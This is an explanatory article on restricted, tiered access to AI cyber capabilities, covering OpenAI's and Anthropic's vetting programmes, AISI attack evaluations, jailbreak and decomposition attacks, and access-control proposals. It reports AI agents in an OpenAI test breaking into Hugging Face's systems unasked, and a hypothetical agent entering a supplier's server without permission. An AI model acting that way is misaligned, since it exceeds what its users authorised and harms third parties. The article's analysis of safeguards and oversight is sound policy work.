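# Restricted access to sensitive AI capabilities, compared with export controls and vetted-user rules in other technologies

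## What is being restricted, and why

Restricted access to sensitive AI capabilities means reserving an AI model, or its most dangerous functions, for people and organisations that the developer or a government has approved. A capability is sensitive when people can use it both to protect and to cause serious harm. Most of the new rules exist because of one such capability, finding exploitable flaws in software. Since early 2026 the leading US developers have offered their strongest models for that work first, or only, to approved users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release, as Ding and Anderson note in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened its GPT-6 Cyber model in November only to selected customers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber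 found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

### Weights, hosted access and safeguards

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's involvement. Most people instead send requests over the internet to a model whose weights stay on the provider's computers, which is called hosted access.

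*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of options for sharing a model. The developer can keep it in-house, host it for customers to use, let customers fine-tune it (train it further) on the provider's machines, or let anyone download the weights, data and code. For access control, the most important step is allowing downloads. Before that, the developer can update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who is using it and for what, according to the definitions in *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI from CTC at West Point. Once the model's files are published, the developer can do none of this, and nobody can recall them.

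Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company layers all three for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Training teaches the model to refuse. Separate programs called classifiers screen the traffic while the model runs. Staff and software look for misuse afterwards and act against the people behind it.

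A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past such safeguards, for instance by disguising a forbidden request as a harmless one. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attack in twelve still worked, though the figure appears to measure only the model's refusals, without the classifiers behind them. In an earlier and broader finding, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts.

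Because these layers are on the provider's side, the provider can set them differently for each account. Astra has at least three settings. Ordinary users get the default. Accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk get a version of the same model that refuses a wider range of cyber requests, and approved defenders can get a less restricted version through the Daybreak programme. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already given approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. If a user turns out to be dishonest, the company can close the account.

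Once a user has downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot cut off that user's access. The user can fine-tune the refusals away or delete the code that blocks harmful uses, and Bengio and colleagues add that the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version. A hosting site can take the file down, which stops casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. The developer's effective choices therefore all come before publication. Chinese companies, long the main source of strong open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), made several of these choices in 2026. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest edition of its Qwen series without the weights, while Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it.

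Removing a capability from a model denies it to honest security researchers as well as criminals, but it can work fairly well. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering harmful material out of the training data can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training, though it may also damage useful abilities.

Hosted access offers protection only while the model weights stay on the host's servers. A thief who copied them would have the most capable models and could remove any safeguards. Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

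### Why one skill serves both sides

OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber response team, used OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the operating system on MikroTik's routers. The researchers directed the work, tested the findings on real systems and reported them to MikroTik, which released fixes. CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed.

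An attacker would have done nearly the same work, searching the software for a mistake and then writing an exploit, a piece of code that uses the mistake to make the router do something its owner did not intend. Defenders also write exploits, because a working one proves to the vendor that the flaw is real and shows how serious it is. The work differs only at the end, when the defender reports the flaw and the attacker uses it. Even after the vendor releases a fix, anyone who knows about the flaw can still attack people who haven't installed it.

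This overlap is called dual use, and it explains why a filter that checks only the request does badly. People with different purposes can type the same request, such as "Find the flaw in this code and show that it works." Some of OpenAI's security partners complained that earlier GPT models refused such questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, and in April the company shifted its emphasis from limiting what models do to verifying who is asking. Vetting, which means checking who an applicant is and what the access is for before granting it, supplies information the prompt does not contain.

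Biology raises the same problem. Knowledge that helps a laboratory develop a treatment can also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and the question alone gives a model little indication of which purpose the user has. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to build biological weapons. A vaccine also takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software fix, which a vendor can often ship in days.

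Controlling the large hosted models also covers only part of the biological risk, because researchers use many specialised AI tools for biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the think tank BISI, reports that 23% of the best-performing tools have high misuse potential, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. It also reports that only 3% of 375 surveyed tools had any safeguards.

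### The findings that made it urgent

Models had been getting better at hacking exercises for some time. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) reports results on capture-the-flag challenges, where the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's scores rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. These challenges test skills one at a time, whereas a real intrusion combines dozens of steps. Until 2026, no model had completed a full simulated intrusion in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced AI.

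AISI's simulation The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take humans 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

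A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With only ten attempts each, the move from three to six could be partly luck. The newer version also finished AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, and this is stronger evidence of improvement. The versions tested in April and May had the same product name, so a rule that restricts a model by name may apply to a model that has changed since it was last tested.

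The simulations are easier to attack than a real target because they have no defenders responding to the attack, no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI concluded from this evidence that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside, but declined to say whether it could break into well-defended ones.

The speed of change is harder to measure. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. But only six tasks in the test set take a human expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them, so the set can no longer measure those models well.

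The second finding concerns well-defended systems, and it comes from a developer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a level called Critical for cybersecurity, above the level called High. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- it can find and build working zero-day exploits (exploits for flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention;
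- it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September it made Astra the first model to carry the designation. Some of the evidence came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new set of 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. While working on that set, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

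OpenAI both wrote the threshold and judged whether Astra had met it, so the finding calls for some caution. Later results from GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, have been partly checked by an outside party. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, Firefox's maker, classified them as high severity and has since fixed many of them. The researchers also produced working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers.

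Besides malicious use, OpenAI names a risk that vetting customers does not address, which is that a model may attack something without anyone asking it to. This happened in July, when agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The actors and their four decisions

A handful of organisations recur throughout the subject.

- **The developers**, above all Anthropic and OpenAI, build the models and run the restricted-access programmes, of which the best known are Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber.
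- **The US Commerce Department** acts here mainly through its **Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)**, which writes and enforces most US export controls on commercial technology.
- **The National Security Agency (NSA)** gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps to protect the US government's classified networks.
- **The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)** helps civilian agencies and the operators of power, water and similar services to defend themselves.
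- **The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)**, also within the Commerce Department, tests AI models, largely by agreement with their developers.
- **The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)** had early access to Mythos Preview and has run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it can compare new models with old ones, as Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out.

These bodies take part in four decisions that news reports often run together.

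The developer ordinarily decides whether to release a model, and a high danger rating does not determine the decision. OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September, two days after designating it Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) argues that Astra's safeguards were strong enough. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview broadly.

A developer can release a model publicly and still limit who may use some of its capabilities. Astra was released to the public without its advanced cyber functions, which went first to a small group of testers. In June, Anthropic made a similar division between two models. The public model, Fable 5, passes some risky cyber and biology requests to an older model, while Mythos 5 went to users of the restricted Mythos Preview programme, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

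Export law can restrict **who may receive a capability abroad**, although developers also make their own choices. OpenAI has given its cyber models to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland and to the EU's cyber agency. Ding and Anderson report that China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and that its draft could also limit the overseas deployment of language models deemed "world-leading".

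**Who may test it** concerns access to a model in order to measure it. A testing institute may have access to a model that its own government's network defenders cannot use, and its results do not by themselves allow or forbid a release. The word "testers" does not always mean outside examiners like AISI, and those who first received Astra's advanced cyber functions appear to have been early users doing security work. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. The order called developers' participation voluntary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026).

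That same month, a US directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by taking both models offline.

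## What an access tier is

An access tier is a level of permitted capability tied to conditions that the user must meet, so two people can send the same request to the same model and get different answers. Tiers let a developer restrict a capability without taking the model offline, which would also cut off honest users.

A tier has six parts:

- the capability unlocked, which may be a separate model or the same model with fewer refusals;
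- eligibility, meaning who may apply at all, such as adults or registered companies;
- evidence of who the applicant is and what the access is for;
- conditions of use, which fix the permitted tasks, targets and staff;
- monitoring, meaning what the provider records and reviews once access begins;
- withdrawal, meaning how access ends, whether after misuse or because the user's circumstances have changed.

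Some arrangements have only some of these parts. If a developer checks applicants carefully and then gives them the model weights, the arrangement has only the first four, so a full tier needs hosted access or something close to it.

### What is easily mistaken for a tier

A paid plan gives more usage, or better models, to anyone who pays. An access tier can require payment, but it must also have another condition. For example, OpenAI requires individuals who apply to its Daybreak programme to have a paid plan, but warns that buying a subscription or signing a contract does not guarantee approval.

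A staged release varies access by date. In 2019 OpenAI published the smaller versions of its language model GPT-2 first, believing they would be less useful for producing things like fake news. Anyone could download the versions released so far. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, objects that this was a very imprecise control, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, and that nothing prevented users from modifying them. Early access for chosen companies, by contrast, is a tier for as long as it lasts, because it depends on who the companies are.

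A content filter checks the request or the answer, while an access tier also depends on who is asking. In practice the two work together, because approving a user often just makes the filter less strict for their account.

A software licence is a set of legal promises about how someone will use a program. The developer may be able to sue a user who breaks them, but the program will still run. Shevlane does not count licences as structured access, but notes that developers can use both. An export licence, by contrast, is a government's permission for a particular transaction.

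### From structured access to differential access

When Shevlane wrote, AI researchers were mostly debating what to publish and what to keep secret. He started from the idea that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use without having a copy. A developer can therefore let people use the model without giving them the underlying information. He called this structured access, a controlled interaction designed to prevent harmful use and stop users from getting around the controls.

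Use controls set who may do what with the model. Controls on modification and reproduction protect those limits by stopping a user from retraining the model to remove them, or building a copy without them.

Use controls can be built into the software or into the procedure around it. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that doesn't want people to use its language model for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, which would also make the model worse for everyone else, or it could ask applicants what they want the model for and reject some of them. Access tiers grew out of the procedural option, and Shevlane already mentions tiered access for different types of user.

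He argues against relying on secrecy because no amount of disclosure lets people do only the good things. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users needed a substitute for the missing code to get anything from the model, and those who found one could use all of it.

One objection to structured access is that it gives developers a great deal of power, including over customers and competitors. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that publishing a model lets people use it but gives them no say in how others use it. The second point is right, but without outside rules of the kind he proposes, the developer still makes every decision.

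Structured access is mainly meant to prevent harm. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applies the idea to cybersecurity and adds a second goal, which is to shape access so that defenders gain more than attackers. The paper calls this differential access. Refusing everyone may leave defenders worse off, because attackers can steal a strong model, build their own or use an open one that is slightly behind. The paper therefore recommends that developers look for defenders they can safely supply even when a model is very dangerous. It sets out three approaches, which developers can mix.

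| Approach | When it fits | What users get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities, or ones that open models already match | Open weights or open interfaces, sometimes with funding or early access for defenders | Attackers can use them too, with little oversight |
| Manage access | Medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities | More capability for users who pass more checks | Paperwork delays honest users, and smaller organisations may fall behind |
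| Deny by default | The highest risks, such as giving minor criminals the abilities of a state | Access for a select few, perhaps only in a supervised setting | Most defenders go without |

Three factors determine the choice. The first is the model's capability, which the paper rates on a scale from AISI. The scale runs from no cyber skill (0) to the skill of a well-resourced state (6). A model is rated by its highest score, so one that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is treated as a 5. The paper concedes that this rating is only a stand-in for risk, which also depends on how quickly attackers and defenders adopt the model.

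The next factor is the defender's maturity (how secure the organisation is and how well it could use the model) and criticality (how much damage would follow if someone attacked it). Microsoft and Cisco score high on both. Many power companies are critical but lack the staff to use such a model, so the paper suggests giving access to the security firms that protect them. Independent researchers are often skilled, but they are numerous and hard to oversee. They would probably be among the first to lose access if the model became much more dangerous.

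The remaining factor is the developer's goal, which has to be fairly specific. A goal such as "reduce flaws in open-source software" could justify access for almost anyone in the field. The people who write the software come first if the goal is to catch flaws before release, and researchers come first if it is to find flaws in software already in use.

The paper then groups the technical controls under three headings:

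- Identity and authentication controls establish who applied and check that the same party is signing in. For the riskiest models this could mean using a terminal inside a guarded building.
- Model capability controls limit what the model does for a given user. Some are blunt, such as a cap on the number of requests, which makes the model less useful for everything. Others affect only cyber work, such as blocking access to a command line or filtering requests for exploits.
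- Monitoring and observability controls record use, from sign-in attempts to the full text of requests.

Developers and defenders are most likely to disagree about monitoring. The text of a request may be the best evidence of misuse, but it may also describe the weak points in a hospital's network. The paper suggests techniques such as homomorphic encryption, which allows data to be analyzed while it stays encrypted. It also notes that developers have a commercial reason to monitor less, since customers may prefer a provider that keeps fewer records.

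### A single rule for all models

Both proposals leave most of the choices to the developer. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to make those choices. These bodies would narrow access as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm grow, and would also consider its demonstrated safety when setting the terms.

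The lowest proposed tier, AI for Learning, covers deliberately limited models that anyone could download and use anonymously. AI for Exploration is for research and development, and requires registration and identity checks that become stricter as the models improve. Full-Scale Frontier AI covers the strongest systems, which only vetted organisations could use, and only for approved purposes. All use would be logged, and the model weights would not be public.

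A system gets a score from 1 to 3 on each of four axes: capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and safety record (S). The highest score decides the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A developer therefore can't get a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it educational. Autonomy alone can also raise a system's tier. Toh and Jain would move a moderately capable model towards the top tier if it could act on outside systems for long periods without supervision.

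They express the principle itself as a limit on the breadth of access, X, which runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone):

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

The limit B must not rise as capability, autonomy or potential consequences increase, and must not fall as demonstrated safety increases. It reaches zero at a ceiling above which, in their view, nobody should build or deploy the system.

The formula sets a direction but no amounts, so two regulators could draw very different curves that both satisfy it. The model is a proposal that has not been tested empirically, and Toh and Jain call their curves illustrative. They also accept that weights leak, that some developers will publish regardless, and that restricting the best models concentrates power.

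MAIAM assigns a whole system to one tier, but Astra's settings vary by account. Astra would almost certainly count as a frontier system under MAIAM, so the public would lose access to the ordinary version unless the regulator agreed to treat that version as a separate, safer system.

### One request at three tiers

A user might ask a model to write a working exploit for a flaw that the software's maker has announced and fixed. That user could be a defender checking the fix or an attacker looking for unpatched machines.

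When the user is **anonymous**, the provider sees only the text. It can recognise a request for an exploit and refuse it, but it can't establish why the user wants one, because an attacker can also write "this is my own server". Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that safety systems generally have this problem because they infer the context of a request from what the user has typed, which makes it easy to fake.

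Refusal is only a partial safeguard, because a user can break the job into questions that each look harmless. Wybitul calls this a decomposition attack. A provider that doesn't know its users will struggle to connect questions sent from different accounts.

**Identified.** The user has passed an identity check. If the document is genuine and belongs to the person who presented it, the provider can identify the user to the police. Wybitul estimates that such a check costs under $2 per user and considers it useful mainly for leaving an audit trail and deterring abuse. The check doesn't show that the user works in security or has permission to test a server, and a criminal with a valid passport and no record would pass. Some programmes also require a physical security key, which makes it harder for a thief to use the account but doesn't stop the owner from lending the key to someone.

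**Vetted** access means the provider has also checked the user's employer and the work the access is for. These checks can establish that the company exists and does security work, and that the applicant works there. They make an honest purpose more likely but cannot prove the purpose of a particular request, since an approved employee can have private motives.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares default and vetted access using a real flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The default GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With vetted access, the same model built a deliberately vulnerable demonstration server, wrote an exploit for it and documented both.

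The user then asked for the exploit to be tested on a live website. The vetted version of GPT-5.5 declined. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers under stronger verification, wrote a program to carry out the attack and tried it on the local demonstration server. The published exchange does not show whether the website's owner had agreed to the test, which was the most important fact by this stage. OpenAI says that wider access will require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether they have authorisation.

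Wybitul argues that such checks can benefit honest users without harming anyone. If a provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, people who decline are no worse off, and people who verify get an answer. This holds for users, but other people are unharmed only if the checks keep out nearly all attackers, because the model now answers questions it used to refuse.

The tradeoffs change when a provider starts requiring verification for requests it used to answer freely. Wybitul estimates that even a rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. A rule covering every question about code would affect far more, since programming is one of the most common uses of these models, so a cyber tier needs a much more precise filter. Wybitul's scheme is only a proposal. It would tie people's names to their questions and could exclude researchers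 in countries that don't issue the required certificates.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an approved security firm tests a client hospital's network with the hospital's permission. Under OpenAI's terms for participants, a customer may give access only to its own personnel who have a valid need for it, and is responsible for everything done with its credentials. The firm's staff can therefore use the model to run the test, but the firm can't give the hospital a login or build the model into a product that the hospital uses.

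The line is less clear when the firm sends the hospital its results. A report may include a working exploit that the model would have refused to write for the hospital directly. A tier controls access to the model but has much less control over what the model has already produced. The ban on outside users also conflicts with the advice in *Asymmetry by Design*, which relies on security firms to pass benefits on to organisations that can't run such tools themselves. OpenAI directs firms with customer-facing services to a separate partner programme.

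When an approved employee changes jobs, their skills and clean record stay the same, but the old job was their evidence of purpose, and the permission to test certain systems belonged to the old employer. If the company holds the approval, the employee's access should end when they leave. But if the employee applied as an individual, the account may keep working even though the reason for granting it is gone.

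Providers have to withdraw access even from people who have done nothing wrong, such as users who leave the employer through which they got it. The provider often won't know that someone has left. OpenAI's terms require customers to report material changes to the information in their application, but the person who can promptly remove a former employee from the approved group is the old employer's administrator. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that developers recheck users regularly, or grant access only until a particular job is done. Either would catch some of these cases without relying on the employer to remember.

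**An AI agent acting for an approved user.** An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and taking many steps itself. It has no identity documents or employer, so it uses credentials issued for a person or an organisation. OpenAI's onboarding guide for companies allows approved automation. It tells customers to keep credentials within an approved internal project, and asks them to name someone to run the first workflow and someone to review it.

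This settles who is responsible, but the vetting assessed a person's purpose, and the agent may depart from that purpose. A user might ask an agent to test one server, and the agent might go through a supplier's server without permission because it judges that to be the quickest way in. The Hugging Face break-in was a case of this kind. Toh and Jain's autonomy axis addresses part of this problem by putting systems that act more independently in a higher tier. The approval also needs to cover the agent itself. It should specify which systems the agent may access, prevent the agent from adding to that list, and require a person who can stop it while it is running.

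## How AI developers' restricted-access programmes work

OpenAI and Anthropic run the best-known restricted-access programmes. OpenAI's began in February 2026 with an automated identity check for individuals, while Anthropic's began in April with a few dozen organisations that the company had chosen. By the end of the year, each company had adopted much of the other's design, and both now reserve their least restricted tier for organisations.

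### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February together with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The company had trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests and set classifiers to monitor traffic, but expected both measures to interfere with legitimate security work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), trusted users would run into these measures less often. Teams that needed a still more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. The usual rules still applied to everyone, including bans on taking data out of other people's systems, making or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing.

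OpenAI also promised $10 million in API credits, which pay for use of its models, to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names the first recipients: Socket and Semgrep, which work on the security of third-party components used in software, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which do vulnerability research.

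On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced the tiers and set out a plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Everyone who passed the basic check would get the existing models with fewer interruptions. Customers willing to prove more about themselves could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less. It could also do binary reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program does without seeing its source code. Analysts need this to study malware because its creators don't publish the source code. OpenAI started with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

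For individuals, the check begins with a photo of a government-issued identity document, which the company Persona processes (Willison, 2026). Biometric Update reports that OpenAI also looks at signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Companies previously applied through their OpenAI representative, according to the website Botcrawl. They can now apply inside the product, where any employee can start an application but only an administrator can submit it. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security capabilities, its planned defensive work and the workspace it will use.

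OpenAI said that nobody should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and it wanted access to depend on clear, objective criteria that software could increasingly apply. The first participants it named two days later were mostly large firms. Eight of the 17 were banks or asset managers, including Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, and most of the others sold security or computing products. Automated checks can open a lower tier to many people, but someone at OpenAI still had to choose who would receive GPT-5.4-Cyber first.

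OpenAI also gave CAISI and the UK's AISI access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. Axios reported at the launch that US government agencies could not yet get the model for their own use.

In May OpenAI repeated the pattern with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI described GPT-5.5-Cyber as mainly more permissive and said it was not intended to be significantly more capable. At the tier below GPT-5.5-Cyber, safeguards still blocked credential theft, techniques for staying hidden inside a system, and attacks on third parties.

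### Daybreak and the rules for Astra

In August OpenAI reorganised the tiers under the name of its security product suite, Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced Daybreak Blue, for general defensive work on the main models, and Daybreak Red, for authorised attack testing and vulnerability research on models trained for security. The first new model in Red was GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on GPT-5.6 Sol. The US government had helped to choose the earliest customers for GPT-5.6 Sol.

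The two tiers change different layers of the safeguards. Blue turned off GPT-5.6 Sol's system-level guardrails but left in place the refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model. Removing those refusals required a different model.

OpenAI measured the effect with requests for advanced work such as getting around a login or linking several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and researchers had complained about its persistent refusals. In one published example, only GPT-5.6-Cyber fulfilled a request for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome.

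OpenAI wrote and ran this test, and it chose requests for offensive security work. The figures therefore don't measure how much Blue helps with its main purpose, tasks such as analysing malware or checking a patch. They do show that a security tester with Blue access would have been hardly better off than a member of the public.

Astra arrived a few weeks later. The public version lacked the advanced cyber functions but could perform defensive tasks, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explained. By the end of November the rules had settled into a grid of models and tiers:

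| Model | No Daybreak approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
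| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Under the exception in the second row, staff enabled only for Blue can get reduced refusals on Astra if their organisation has Red approval, but a freelance researcher with Blue approval can't. OpenAI has said it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue generally, but for now Blue approval alone changes nothing on the strongest general models.

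Individuals cannot apply for Red, although a few hold it as an exception. This is a change from August, when OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations.

Approval also has no effect until someone turns on the access. In a company, an administrator must first enable Daybreak for particular people or projects. The user must then turn on a setting before making a request; otherwise, the ordinary refusals apply. Even then, the system may stop a request, slow it down or pass it to another model, or the model may decline.

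Organisations in Red need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November. Before approving an organisation, OpenAI verifies its security setup. Requests sent through the programming interface must come from internet addresses on an approved list. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, which addresses the risk of an agent attacking something else. The new safeguards also include more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reporting from the security news site CyberScoop.

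### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's first programme, Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview from April so that they could search their own software for flaws. It had no public access tiers for users to move up through. Axios reported about 40 organisations, while Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, gives about 50 initial partners.

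Anthropic said it limited access to a small group of selected users because it couldn't yet separate good uses from bad ones reliably enough. A general release would need safeguards that stopped misuse without blocking defenders, and Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them.

For Project Glasswing, its restricted cybersecurity AI programme, Anthropic chose organisations that secure the most critical software. In June it added about 150 more in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that this brought the total to roughly 200 and that each had to meet Anthropic's security criteria. The company said that in later rounds it would favour providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers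 of critical open-source software, and safety testers. These priorities resemble the criticality and maturity factors in *Asymmetry by Design*.

Axios reported that many organisations had spent the two months before the June launches lobbying Anthropic for access. This was presumably easier for a firm with contacts at the company than for a small water utility.

Teams outside Glasswing could use the first version of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which was free and had a single level. It relaxed the safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security professionals but didn't include Mythos.

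### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June, Anthropic separated the public Fable 5 from the restricted Mythos 5, which let it sell its Mythos class of models widely without opening their cyber functions to everyone. Claude Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5 diverts.

Instead of refusing, this arrangement gives the user a reply from a less capable model. People whose harmless questions resemble harmful ones therefore get the weaker model too. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the filter would divert some legitimate security work.

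The split made a formal vetting programme more urgent, because the public could now see which capability it lacked but had no standard way to request access. Anthropic was already working on such a programme but gave no date for it. Later that month, a US directive led the company to take both models offline.

After the models returned, Anthropic widened access by letting business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, August). The customer supplies the code and the tool defines the task, which leaves less room for misuse than a conversation with the model would. The company also set up a fund with $35 million in credits for organisations that patch open-source software or automate that work.

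### The Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing and the older verification programme into one scheme with three tiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) made its most capable models available at every tier, including Mythos 5.1. The tiers differ in how much security work the safeguards allow. The rules in force at the start of December are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

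| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and ranking flaws | Authorised attack testing, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attack testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
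| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

Some things stay forbidden throughout, such as extortion, attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, and physical damage.

An individual who applies for Defense Access must provide an identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. Organisations must also attest that they protect their accounts with more than a password and replace their API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will require sign-in methods that resist phishing and will no longer accept long-lived API keys.

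Red Team Access requires evidence of a track record. An established testing firm can show one of several credentials, such as a recent credit for a flaw listed in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such a credential can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has at least two testers with recognised certificates, has public information about its services, and can show recent evidence of real work, such as a client reference or a redacted test report.

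A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses, must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The company must also attest that it runs background checks on its people and controls the devices they use. Anthropic can't easily check many of these promises from outside, although it asks for links to independent registries where they exist and says that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

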